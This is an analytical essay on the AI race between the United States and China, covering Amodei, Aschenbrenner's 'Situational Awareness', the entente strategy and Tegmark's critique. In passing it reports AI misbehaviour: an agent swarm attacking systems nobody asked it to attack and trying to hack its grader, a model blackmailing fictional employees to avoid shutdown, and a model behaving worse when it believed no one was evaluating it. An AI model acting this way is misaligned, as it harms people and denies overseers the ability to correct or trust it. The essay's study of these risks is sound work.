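Amodei (2026) gives the best reason to think it matters who builds AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. It rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If this is right, a careful country could face a much lower risk than a careless one.

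It is harder to show that the careful country is the United States. Amodei's September essay says that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". But the same essay describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and says that every leading company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that American companies have these risks under control.

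Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules that govern it. A free press and independent courts may make it harder to hide an accident, but being a democracy doesn't make a country's companies careful. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so the claim needs better evidence than the company's word.

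### Does racing remove more risk than it adds?

One technical argument against slowing AI down is that it might slow safety research too, because safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems, and those systems can increasingly do safety research themselves. Amodei used to think along these lines. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

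Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it, so they will know less about safety when they reach any given level of capability. A lot of safety research also consists of tests to determine when a developer should stop, and those are not much use to a developer who can't stop. Rendall and colleagues, who compare a race between several powers to "global Russian roulette", add that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety.

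Even if alignment were perfect, a country losing the AI race would still have a motive to attack first. Legislatures and treaty negotiators also can't work twice as fast just because engineers do.

### A rule for deciding

These premises are easier to weigh as quantities than as statements to accept or reject. Let a safe outcome with the home country ahead be worth 1, a safe outcome with the rival ahead be worth *v*, and a catastrophe be worth 0. If an option carries a risk *c* of catastrophe and a chance *w* of being first, it is worth

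(1 − *c*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)*v*)

The first bracket is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The second is the average value of what follows, depending on who gets there first.

Suppose, for illustration, that racing gives a country an 80% chance of being first, while holding back unilaterally gives it a 30% chance and carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If a rival's safe victory is worth 0.3, holding back is worth 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46, and racing is worth 0.86 × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the risk of catastrophe from racing. Racing is therefore better if that risk is below about 47%. If a rival's safe victory is worth 0.8, holding back is worth about 0.77 and the limit falls to about 19%.

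A person can consistently accept almost even odds of killing everyone if they think badly enough of the rival. Two people who agree completely about the technology can also disagree about racing if they judge the rival differently.

The example assumes that the risk is the same whoever wins. An advocate of racing could fairly object that the home country would be more careful than its rival. Suppose that an AI built by the rival has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one built by the home country without hurrying has a 10% chance. With *v* at 0.3, racing is better as long as the home country's own hurried AI is less than about 57% likely to cause a catastrophe. With *v* at 0.8, the limit is still about 41%. This is the best case for racing on safety grounds, because it holds even for someone who doesn't much mind who rules. It depends almost entirely on evidence that the rival would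 be that reckless and that the home country would not.

Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" because both countries lose if either crosses the finish line. In the formula, this means that *c* is close to 1 for racing, so *w* and *v* make little difference.

### The option people leave out

Hardly anyone recommends that one side hold back alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. Even Pause AI, which it calls the most extreme organization of this kind, asks mainly for an enforced treaty that includes China.

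A third option is to seek an agreement, which may fail. In this example, if the agreement holds, the risk of catastrophe is 5% and the home country has a 60% chance of being first. If it fails, the country is no worse off than if it had held back alone. With a 50% chance of success and *v* at 0.3, the agreement is worth about 0.57. If racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, it is worth about 0.52. That is more than holding back alone, at 0.46, but less than the agreement, so someone who overlooks the agreement will race, while someone who considers all three options will negotiate.

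| Value of a rival's safe victory (*v*) | Highest risk at which racing beats holding back alone | Highest risk at which racing also beats the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 66% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 14% |
| 1 (as good as winning) | 10% | 8% |

If racing carries a 40% risk and *v* is 0.3, the agreement needs only about a 25% chance of holding to be the better choice. Aschenbrenner would call even this too optimistic. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheats in secret could win everything. A failed agreement might then be worse than open restraint. If cheating cuts the home country's chance of being first to 20%, the agreement needs about a 42% chance of holding. That is demanding, but it is as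 much a reason to work on verification as to race. Racing also lowers the odds of an agreement, which people who treat those odds as fixed tend to forget.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of two countries that can each race or pause. The model sets the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. For evenly matched countries in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all race, the paper's formulas imply that each should answer a pause with a pause once a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Pausing while the other races makes sense only above about 8.9 times. Between those figures, each country does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute,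 which campaigns against building superintelligence, and the 15% is a loose reading of expert surveys. Still, the model contradicts the common claim that self-interest always favours racing.

A country can also race a little more carefully. Astral Codex Ten estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race with China by perhaps 1–2%. With *v* at 0.3, a safety rule that cut the chance of being first from 80% to 78% would be worth adopting if it reduced the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, even for someone determined to win.

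### Is lasting authoritarian rule as bad as extinction?

Much of the disagreement about racing is about *v*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and Aschenbrenner gives a reason for this fear. Past dictatorships ended because people rebelled, soldiers refused orders or generals staged a coup. A dictator with superintelligence could replace the police and the army with machines that always obey, and watch every citizen for signs of dissent. No one inside the country could then remove him or his successors, and if he also ruled the world, no one outside could either.

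Aschenbrenner says that he doesn't know what the right values are, and that free societies are valuable because they can find and correct their mistakes. His argument therefore doesn't depend on American values being superior. A permanent dictatorship would end this correction for everyone who lived afterwards. If the regime were cruel enough, it could be worse than extinction, and *v* would be negative.

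One reply is that people would still be alive under a dictatorship. Billions of people have lived under one, and very few would have preferred that everyone they knew die. Extinction is certain to be permanent, while the permanence of a dictatorship is only a forecast, and no permanent dictatorship has ever existed. Even a small chance of reform in each century becomes a large chance over a long enough future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, which would make racing look worse than it does in their payoff tables.

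*v* is also an average over the possible outcomes of a Chinese victory, which might lead to world dictatorship or to a world in which China is the strongest country and behaves much as strong countries usually do. Aschenbrenner concedes that he does not know the Chinese government's intentions and that it might behave responsibly. Suppose there is a 30% chance of permanent tyranny, worth 0.1, and a 70% chance of an unpleasant but tolerable order, worth 0.9. Then *v* is 0.66, and the limit on racing in the original example is about 26%. Quoting the worst case alone therefore isn't enough to show that *v* is low, even if that case is horrifying.

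The home country's victory may also be worth less than 1. Aschenbrenner writes that it will be difficult for anyone to resist using superintelligence to crush opposition, and that presumably includes Americans. Amodei names AI companies as the next source of danger after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres and can influence millions of users. If the home country's victory is worth 0.8 instead of 1, and *v* is 0.3, the limit falls from 47% to about 42%. For someone in Kenya or Brazil, who would have no vote in either country, the two victories may be even closer in value.

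A dictator can use a superintelligence only if it obeys. If there is a 60% chance that a Chinese superintelligence would escape control, the chance that it leads to a lasting Chinese dictatorship is at most 40%. The more difficult someone thinks control is, the less reason they have to fear such a dictatorship. Tegmark thinks control is very difficult, while Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, so Amodei has more reason to fear one.

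## Situational Awareness: the case for an American project

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is closer to Amodei than to Tegmark on how hard it would be to control a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can learn to do it if they get enough time, and much of his case for an American lead is that it would give them that time.

The best-known argument for an American race to superintelligence, "Situational Awareness", came from an AI safety researcher. Aschenbrenner published the 165-page essay in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on the alignment team, to which the company had promised 20% of its computing power. OpenAI fired him that April after he raised concerns about its security, according to a course page from Aalborg University. He dedicated the essay to his former colleague Ilya Sutskever and thanked several prominent figures in AI safety for discussions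 that shaped it.

### From straight lines to superintelligence

The first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, extends past trends. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, the computing power that OpenAI used to train a model grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000. Better algorithms made that power another 10 to 100 times more effective. Aschenbrenner compares the resulting improvement to a preschooler growing into a smart high-school student. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected at least 100 times more computing power, possibly 1,000 times, and roughly another hundredfold gain from algorithms, for a combined gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times.

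He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for letting a model use abilities it already has, for instance by giving it tools and room to reason. Unhobbling would turn chatbots into agents that can work alone for long periods. A second jump as large as the first would then produce, by 2027, models that can do the work of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner called this "strikingly plausible" but, as *Summary of Situational Awareness* points out, gave no probabilities.

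The argument is weakest where it translates computing power into school years. Researchers can measure computing power fairly well, but nobody has a scale for measuring the gap in ability between a preschooler and a high-school student, and Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison is flawed. He also warned that companies were running out of internet text to train on, which could stall progress unless they found new methods.

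Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to follow. Once a model can do AI research, a company can run hundreds of millions of copies, and he thinks they could make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. By his figures, that progress would be equivalent to having about 100,000 times as much computing power, so the copies could repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 without any new chips.

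### Why theft matters so much

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner says the scenario that worries him most is China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. China could then start its own, and the American lead would vanish.

In the short term, he was even more worried about research secrets, the discoveries that make training more efficient. He predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. RAND gives a similar account of the value of these secrets, reporting that better algorithms roughly tripled effective computing power each year from 2012 to 2023. Research secrets are harder to guard than weights, because a company can keep weights on a few protected servers, while its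 secrets are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

Companies have little reason to fix this on their own. If strict security slowed one company by 10%, it would lose ground to its American competitors. But the country would be much better off accepting that slowdown than letting everyone else take its research. This is a good argument for government involvement even if one rejects the rest of the essay, because a stolen model is dangerous in the hands of terrorists too. Sealing off a data centre also makes it harder for a misbehaving model to escape.

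### The Project

Aschenbrenner expected the American government to react to AI as it had to Covid. In early 2020, the government went from ignoring the virus to shutting down the country and spending more than a tenth of national income within weeks. In *The Project*, he predicted that frightening demonstrations of AI would cause a similar turn, and that a government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

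Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. Aschenbrenner imagined something looser, more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, in which private companies would do the work under contract and could later sell civilian products. He also wanted more oversight than the Manhattan Project had, and suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials.

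He wants the government involved partly because an AI company's chief executive could use a superintelligence to overthrow it, and he argues that trusting any chief executive with that ability would be reckless. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, whereas AI companies' governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also argues that regulation would be too slow, because an intelligence explosion would require life-or-death decisions every week based on confusing evidence.

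Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members would join the Project as partners, pooling their scientists, chips and factories with the United States. Other countries, including non-democracies, could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. China would get a similar offer once it had clearly lost the race.

In *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner sums up his position as "AGI realism". He sets it against the "doomers", who want to pause, and the accelerationists, who in his view deny the danger. It has three tenets:

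1. "Superintelligence is a matter of national security."
2. "America must lead."
3. "We need to not screw it up."

The third point covers both weapons of mass destruction and AI that people cannot fully control. Under the second point, Aschenbrenner adds in brackets that American leadership is "the only path to safe AGI, too". This claim connects the safety argument to the national security argument, and he defends it at length elsewhere.

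### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner's defence is that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. He writes that a lead of one to two years could allow perhaps six extra months for alignment during the intelligence explosion, while a lead of one to two months would leave no room for safety.

His own figures show why the difference is so large. If AI research in both countries is running at ten times its normal speed and the leader stops for six months while the rival continues, the leader gives up five years of ordinary progress. A leader that was 18 months ahead would still be a year ahead when it restarted, but one that was two months ahead would be four months behind. Those four months equal more than three years of progress at the normal speed, and Aschenbrenner thinks a gap of months could be permanent.

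Some of his safety demands are fairly specific. In *Superalignment*, he asks developers to isolate their most powerful systems from the internet, monitor them with other AI systems, and keep their written reasoning readable for as long as possible. He wants developers to avoid the riskiest training methods until they have no choice, and to be ready to give a large share of their computing power to alignment. He also wants them to take the decision to build each new generation as seriously as a military operation. Quoting the essay in favour of racing without these conditions changes its argument.

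Aschenbrenner does not say what test result should trigger the six-month delay, or who could overrule it. He gives six months only as an example, and does not explain why alignment would take six months rather than six years. He says no AI company has shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety, which is one reason he wants the government in charge. But he is not confident that the government would be competent.

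Aschenbrenner's optimism rests partly on an experiment he helped run at OpenAI. The researchers used a weak model to supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence. The strong model did better than its supervisor but fell short of its full ability. Aschenbrenner thinks several methods of this kind could align systems slightly smarter than people, and those systems could then work out how to align their successors. By then, people would have to trust much of what the systems told them, a prospect he calls terrifying.

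Aschenbrenner also says that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons, destructive wars and dictatorships that last for billions of years. Someone with these priorities has more reason to race than someone who mainly fears losing control, so the essay is only partly an example of an extinction warning becoming an argument for winning the race.

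### Counting the words

A column on Relaciones Internacionales – Comunicación Internacional, a Spanish-language site on world affairs, complained that the essay "pivots from being a warning to humanity to a rallying cry". *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, July 2024) made the same charge in more detail, using Sears's theory that when great powers put the nation first, they fail to solve problems that endanger everyone.

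Deogin supported the charge with word counts. Aschenbrenner uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of his 7 uses of "existential", 3 are about an "existential race" with China, and only 1 is clearly about AI's threat to humanity.

The counts are decent evidence of emphasis. A writer mainly concerned with human survival would probably not produce these numbers, and a reader who skimmed the essay would come away thinking about China. But word counts are a crude guide to what someone is arguing. Two of the three passages about an "existential race" warn that such a race would leave no margin for safety, which is a reason to avoid one. The single use that Deogin credits to humanity is about new means of mass death rather than AI escaping control, so there Deogin gives Aschenbrenner too much credit. One of the remaining three uses is about Covid.

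Counting the word "humanity" also misses passages about "mankind", "self-destruction" and "rogue superintelligence". Aschenbrenner devotes about 21 of his 165 pages to alignment, slightly more than to security against theft.

Counting mentions also cannot distinguish a means from an end, since a fire brigade's manual may mention hoses more often than people. In a reply to the post, Stephen Clare argued that Aschenbrenner sees national security as a way to safeguard humanity's future, and that Deogin had treated a disagreement about incentives as a choice between two stories. Deogin, writing as GideonF, answered that a race run for humanity's sake is just as dangerous as one run out of nationalism.

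That answer is right about the race itself, but a government's motive still affects what happens later. A government that sees the lead as a means to safety has at least some reason to use it that way, unlike one that wants supremacy for its own sake.

### Does the essay help to create the race?

Aschenbrenner says his main claim describes what will happen, whether people like it or not. Deogin replies that such a forecast can bring about what it predicts. If American officials come to believe a race is unavoidable, they will start one, and China will respond.

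In the essay, Aschenbrenner advocates the Project as well as describing it. He calls it the only sane option, says that an early start "seems better" than a late one, and tells the researchers who might join that it will be their duty to serve. One commenter on Deogin's post agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's analysis and was already planning around it, but still thought he had written the essay to make its story come true.

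There is some evidence that Aschenbrenner's essay was influential. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before his essay brought the idea into the mainstream. A commission that advises Congress on China later recommended such a project. This shows that he popularized the idea, but it doesn't show that officials would have ignored China without him.

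Deogin also argued that AGI would cost so much that only a government in a national emergency would pay for it. On this view, AGI would arrive much later without the alarm, and governments would lose little by pausing, since they would only be giving up an enormous expense. This part of the critique has held up poorly, because private companies have been willing to pay without a national project. IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* reports that the five largest cloud companies were on course for about $800 billion of capital spending in 2026, so avoiding the language of national security would probably not have slowed private companies much.

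### Is pausing dismissed without argument?

Deogin complained that Aschenbrenner dismisses the idea of a pause with the words "clearly not the way". The reasoning also looked circular to Deogin, because Aschenbrenner uses the needs of national security to rule out a pause, and then uses the lack of any alternative to argue for treating AI as a matter of national security.

In the passage on treaties in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that any government worried enough about superintelligence to sign a safety treaty would also understand what it could gain by breaking it.

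This is a serious objection to a treaty signed in the middle of a close race, but it is much weaker against one signed earlier. Deogin noted that the 1946 talks failed partly because the United States already had the bomb. No country has a superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to surrender one. Aschenbrenner accepts that the leader may have to stop for six months, but he objects to relying on a rival to stop as well.

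Deogin was less fair in saying that Aschenbrenner had failed to consider how a threat to nuclear deterrence could lead to war. Aschenbrenner wrote that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". He gave the risk of a desperate Chinese attack as a reason to offer China a deal once the United States was clearly winning, though China might not wait for that offer.

Other readers defended Aschenbrenner on practical grounds. One argued that restraint faced too much political opposition, and that Republicans who saw AI safety as a left-wing cause might at least listen to security officials. Deogin answered that ordinary measures such as technical standards and testing were a safer fallback than a national emergency. But Deogin had already conceded that it might be easier to win support for the national argument, and quoted an unnamed scholar who said that Aschenbrenner had chosen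 a large impact over a positive one.

Another commenter, Seth Herd, agreed that Aschenbrenner was wrong to present his conclusion as the only one possible, but thought his proposed course was more likely than not the best one. The two sides were closer than the critique's title suggests. Deogin accepted that the critique would not persuade someone who thinks cooperation is very difficult, alignment is fairly easy, and an American lead would produce the best future. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of international cooperation.

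### The forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical forecast has held up well. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) questioned the assumptions behind AGI by 2027, and many experts would have agreed at the time. In September 2026, Amodei reported an acceleration, with AI systems helping to build their successors. This is the start of the process Aschenbrenner described, about when he expected it.

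He was also roughly right about revenue. He expected AI to bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2026. By April of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached annual revenue rates of $24 billion and $30 billion, according to CAIA's *Chronicles of an Allocator*. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's rate had risen to about $50 billion. These figures leave out what other companies earn from AI.

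Aschenbrenner's account of the American lead has held up less well. He expected American companies to be years ahead by default and to lose that advantage mainly through theft. But DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI's, partly by learning from the release. Outsiders can't rule out that spies helped in this or other cases. If selling a product reveals that much, though, guards and background checks will not preserve a lead of one or two years. A company would also have to keep its best models to itself, which is hard for a business that needs customers. This is a bigger problem for the case for racing than a missed date would be, because Aschenbrenner himself says a lead of only a few months would leave no room for safety.

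The Project has not started. In July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* described AI development as mostly private, with minimal oversight, and in late 2026 the leading companies were still commercial rivals. Aschenbrenner expected the Project by 2028, so he could still be right. But he also expected alarming demonstrations of AI to push the US government towards a single national effort. After the attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents in 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace instead.

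### The fund

After leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched the fund alongside the essay. The fund shares the essay's name, and the course page from Aalborg University puts it at over $1.5 billion. He was already betting on AI before that. In the essay's last chapter, he remarks that going "all-in leveraged long Nvidia in early 2023", an amplified bet on the main maker of AI chips, had worked out well.

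A national project that spent trillions of dollars on chips and power plants would greatly benefit investments like these, and a long pause would hurt them. "Situational Awareness" also advertised a new fund very well, because it told wealthy readers that a few hundred people understood what was coming and that its author was one of them.

None of this shows that Aschenbrenner was insincere. A person who really expected AGI by 2027 would buy Nvidia shares, and he had bought them more than a year before he published. Many AI investors would also dislike some of his proposals, such as security rules that slow companies down, government control of the most powerful models, and a possible six-month halt at the most profitable moment.

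Aschenbrenner's fund is a poor reason to distrust his forecasts about spending and revenue. Those forecasts are what investors would most like to hear, but they have turned out to be roughly right. His case against pausing deserves more scrutiny because he had a lot of money at stake and the essay spends very little space on it.

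## The entente strategy: a coalition of democracies in front

Four months after "Situational Awareness", Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies, rather than the United States alone, should get ahead in AI. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about what AI could do for medicine and poor countries, and the plan takes up only a few paragraphs in a section on peace and governance. Amodei calls it his "current guess" and does not claim to have invented it, noting in a footnote that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper with roughly the same content.

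RAND does not appear to have released that paper, so Amodei's few paragraphs are the main public statement of the idea. In 2026 RAND published a quite different proposal, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. It recommends that the United States focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and is explicitly not a plan for winning the race.

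### The plan, step by step

Amodei expects AI to improve human health almost by default, but he doesn't expect the same for democracy, because AI also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" (roughly what others call AGI) arrives.

The coalition would begin by securing its supply chain, especially for advanced chips. It would train bigger models as fast as it could ("scaling quickly") while keeping chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. Amodei hopes this would give the coalition a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", which it would use to gain military superiority.

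Alongside this pressure, the coalition would offer more and more countries a share in AI's benefits in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. As these countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until their best option was to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year when the Soviet Union broke up and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

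Amodei compares offering other countries the benefits of AI to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. The precedent is mixed, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. A coalition could share a malaria vaccine without sharing the AI that designed it, but some of the benefits he has in mind, such as "AI finance ministers", would let other countries use a very capable system.

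The carrot may also not appeal to the governments that most need persuading. Amodei hopes that democracies will use their superior AI to "win the information war" inside autocracies, through channels the authorities can't block. He imagines dissidents carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. A Chinese official who read this would conclude that accepting the deal would only delay losing power. Ordinary Chinese people might be much better off under the deal, but their government would be the one negotiating it.

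Amodei wants the coalition to avert "AI-powered authoritarianism", which he finds "too terrible to contemplate". His case for the coalition doesn't mention losing control of AI, so the entente began as an argument about who should rule rather than as a repurposed extinction warning. Such warnings still gave it some authority, because Amodei had signed the best-known one the year before.

### Who would belong to it?

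Aschenbrenner's Project also has room for allies, but the American government would run it. Amodei leaves development to private companies, which would work closely with several democratic governments. Aschenbrenner would require countries that want a share of the benefits to give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules, while Amodei would ask them to support the promotion of democracy and says nothing about safety rules. Aschenbrenner's terms would better suit someone who mainly fears losing control of AI.

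Amodei did not say which countries would belong. He wrote of "the US and its allies" in January 2025 and of "the US and its democratic allies" a year later. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he was still calling for a democratic coalition in June 2026. In his essays up to January 2026, he doesn't explain who would decide whether a model was safe to release, how members would divide the chips, or what would happen to a member that stopped being a democracy. That last case is plausible, since Amodei himself writes that the safeguards against abuse of power are eroding in some democracies.

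Without rules for making decisions, the coalition would probably do whatever the US government and a few American companies wanted. Other members would have some leverage, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. But the plan gives them no way to stop an American company from training a model they consider unsafe.

Allies against a common danger need not all be democracies. The original Entente, formed before the First World War, allied Britain and France with tsarist Russia. *The Coalition*, published by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, lists several such alliances, including the one between China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a ten-year civil war to fight Japan. If the common danger is runaway AI, China is an obvious ally, so excluding it makes sense only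 if its government is a large part of the danger.

### What chips can buy

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* appeared in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Amodei argued that restrictions on chip sales to China had become "even more existentially important", though they might seem pointless if a Chinese company could build such a capable model with fewer chips.

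He reasons that when training gets cheaper, companies still spend at least as much as before and get a smarter model. A better method would therefore make every chip more useful, and whoever has more chips would stay ahead.

Amodei also thought R1 was less impressive than it looked. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, perhaps a third to a half as many as a major American AI company, and the model underlying R1 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Reasoning models were so new that a little spending still produced large gains, which let several companies catch up at once. He expected this to end as spending grew. If he was right, the four months DeepSeek took to follow OpenAI's o1 are a poor guide to how long a lead can last.

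Amodei guessed that better methods make training about four times as efficient each year, which allows a rough estimate of how far ahead more chips would put the coalition. If the coalition had ten times as many chips as China and both used the same methods, China would need about 20 months of better methods to match what the coalition could already train. If AI researchers raised the yearly gain to sixteen times, the gap would shrink to 10 months. Faster progress therefore shortens the lead that a given chip advantage provides, unless the coalition can keep its new methods secret.

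Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost everyone at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, the world would be "bipolar". He did not expect that balance to be stable, because he thought China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar" for a while, and the United States and its allies might use AI to build better AI and make a temporary lead last. He argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but could hardly hide a hundred billion dollars' worth. His doubt that parity would last explains much of the strategy, since a coalition that could accept a balance of power would have less reason to hurry.

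The plan had narrowed by the time of this essay, which does not discuss losing control of AI and keeps the offer to share AI's benefits only in a footnote, where the stated aim is to prevent military dominance, not to deny anyone better medicine. In February 2025, after a summit in Paris, Anthropic listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" as a subject for the next summit, alongside AI's risks and economic effects. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* reluctantly preferred an American "AI dystopia" to a Chinese one, but did not accept that these were the only possibilities.

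### A lead to spend on safety

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives the coalition a second purpose. It treats loss of control as a serious danger and cites examples from Anthropic's laboratory. In one experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down, and models from other leading companies often did the same. Amodei doesn't think such failures are inevitable or even probable from first principles, but he calls the risk real and hard to address.

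Amodei also thinks nobody can stop the technology. If every company in the democracies agreed to stop, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". But denying those countries chips could slow them, which would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. In a footnote, he limits this advantage to a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to get ahead partly by scaling quickly. By 2026 he was putting more emphasis on slowing its rivals, and he wanted to use some of the time gained for caution.

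For anyone worried about extinction, this is a much better argument than the original. But the main policy stayed the same while the emphasis moved from freedom to military dominance and then to safety, which is a little awkward. Amodei may have wanted the chip controls and kept finding reasons for them, but it is at least as likely that one policy serves several of his purposes. He acknowledges that these purposes conflict, writing that taking time over safety is "in genuine tension" with the need to stay ahead of authoritarian countries.

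The essay also ranks the actors who might use powerful AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. Amodei admits that it is awkward for him, as the head of an AI company, to make this last judgement. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

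China comes first because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that these facts concern how China treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether it is aggressive abroad. Amodei had said in the DeepSeek essay that the Chinese government "has behaved aggressively on the world stage", without giving examples. The objection is good because the strategy depends on what China would do to other countries.

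Anthropic stands to gain from much of this strategy, because chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors and democratic armies are customers. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the defence contractor Palantir. However, Anthropic also supported laws in California and New York that make large AI companies, including itself, disclose more about their safety practices.

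The strategy also resembles Anthropic's reason for existing, which Lawfare quotes as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety had better be at the frontier. The entente strategy applies the same reasoning to democracies. Someone who founded a company on that reasoning probably believes the national version sincerely, but may also be slow to notice its main weakness, which is that joining a race can speed up everyone else in it.

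### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei the same month the entente proposal appeared. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that the winner of the race would own a machine nobody knows how to control, so no human side would win. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree such a machine could take over, and only predict that they won't lose control of theirs.

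According to Tegmark, most alignment work trains language models "not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things". He says the first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and that research on controlling such combinations has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He does not believe that companies are keeping good plans secret, because a company that lost the race would want the winner's AGI to be under control.

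*The Adolescence of Technology* describes a rough plan in which Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of values, examines the model's internals for signs of deception, monitors it in use and publishes the problems it finds. But Amodei reports that a test model behaved worse when researchers made it believe nobody was evaluating it. The plan lacks the kind of number Tegmark wants, such as the failure rate of under 0.0001% an hour for jet engines.

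The lack of a number shows only that control is unproven. Tegmark bases his stronger claim, that control will fail, on his judgement of a field his research group has worked in since 2017. Amodei also relies on judgement, and thinks that people who don't build AI systems every day are bad at predicting how those systems behave. The incidents of 2026 make Tegmark's view harder to dismiss, but they don't settle whether control will fail.

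Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them with specific goals. Governments would set safety standards for it as they do for drugs and aircraft, with few rules for harmless tools and strict ones for dangerous tools. AGI would not be allowed until its makers could quantitatively guarantee its safety. Tegmark thinks this would serve American security better than the entente, because the country could have nearly all of AI's benefits without risking the overthrow of its own government. Military AI could continue, since commanders also want to keep control of their weapons.

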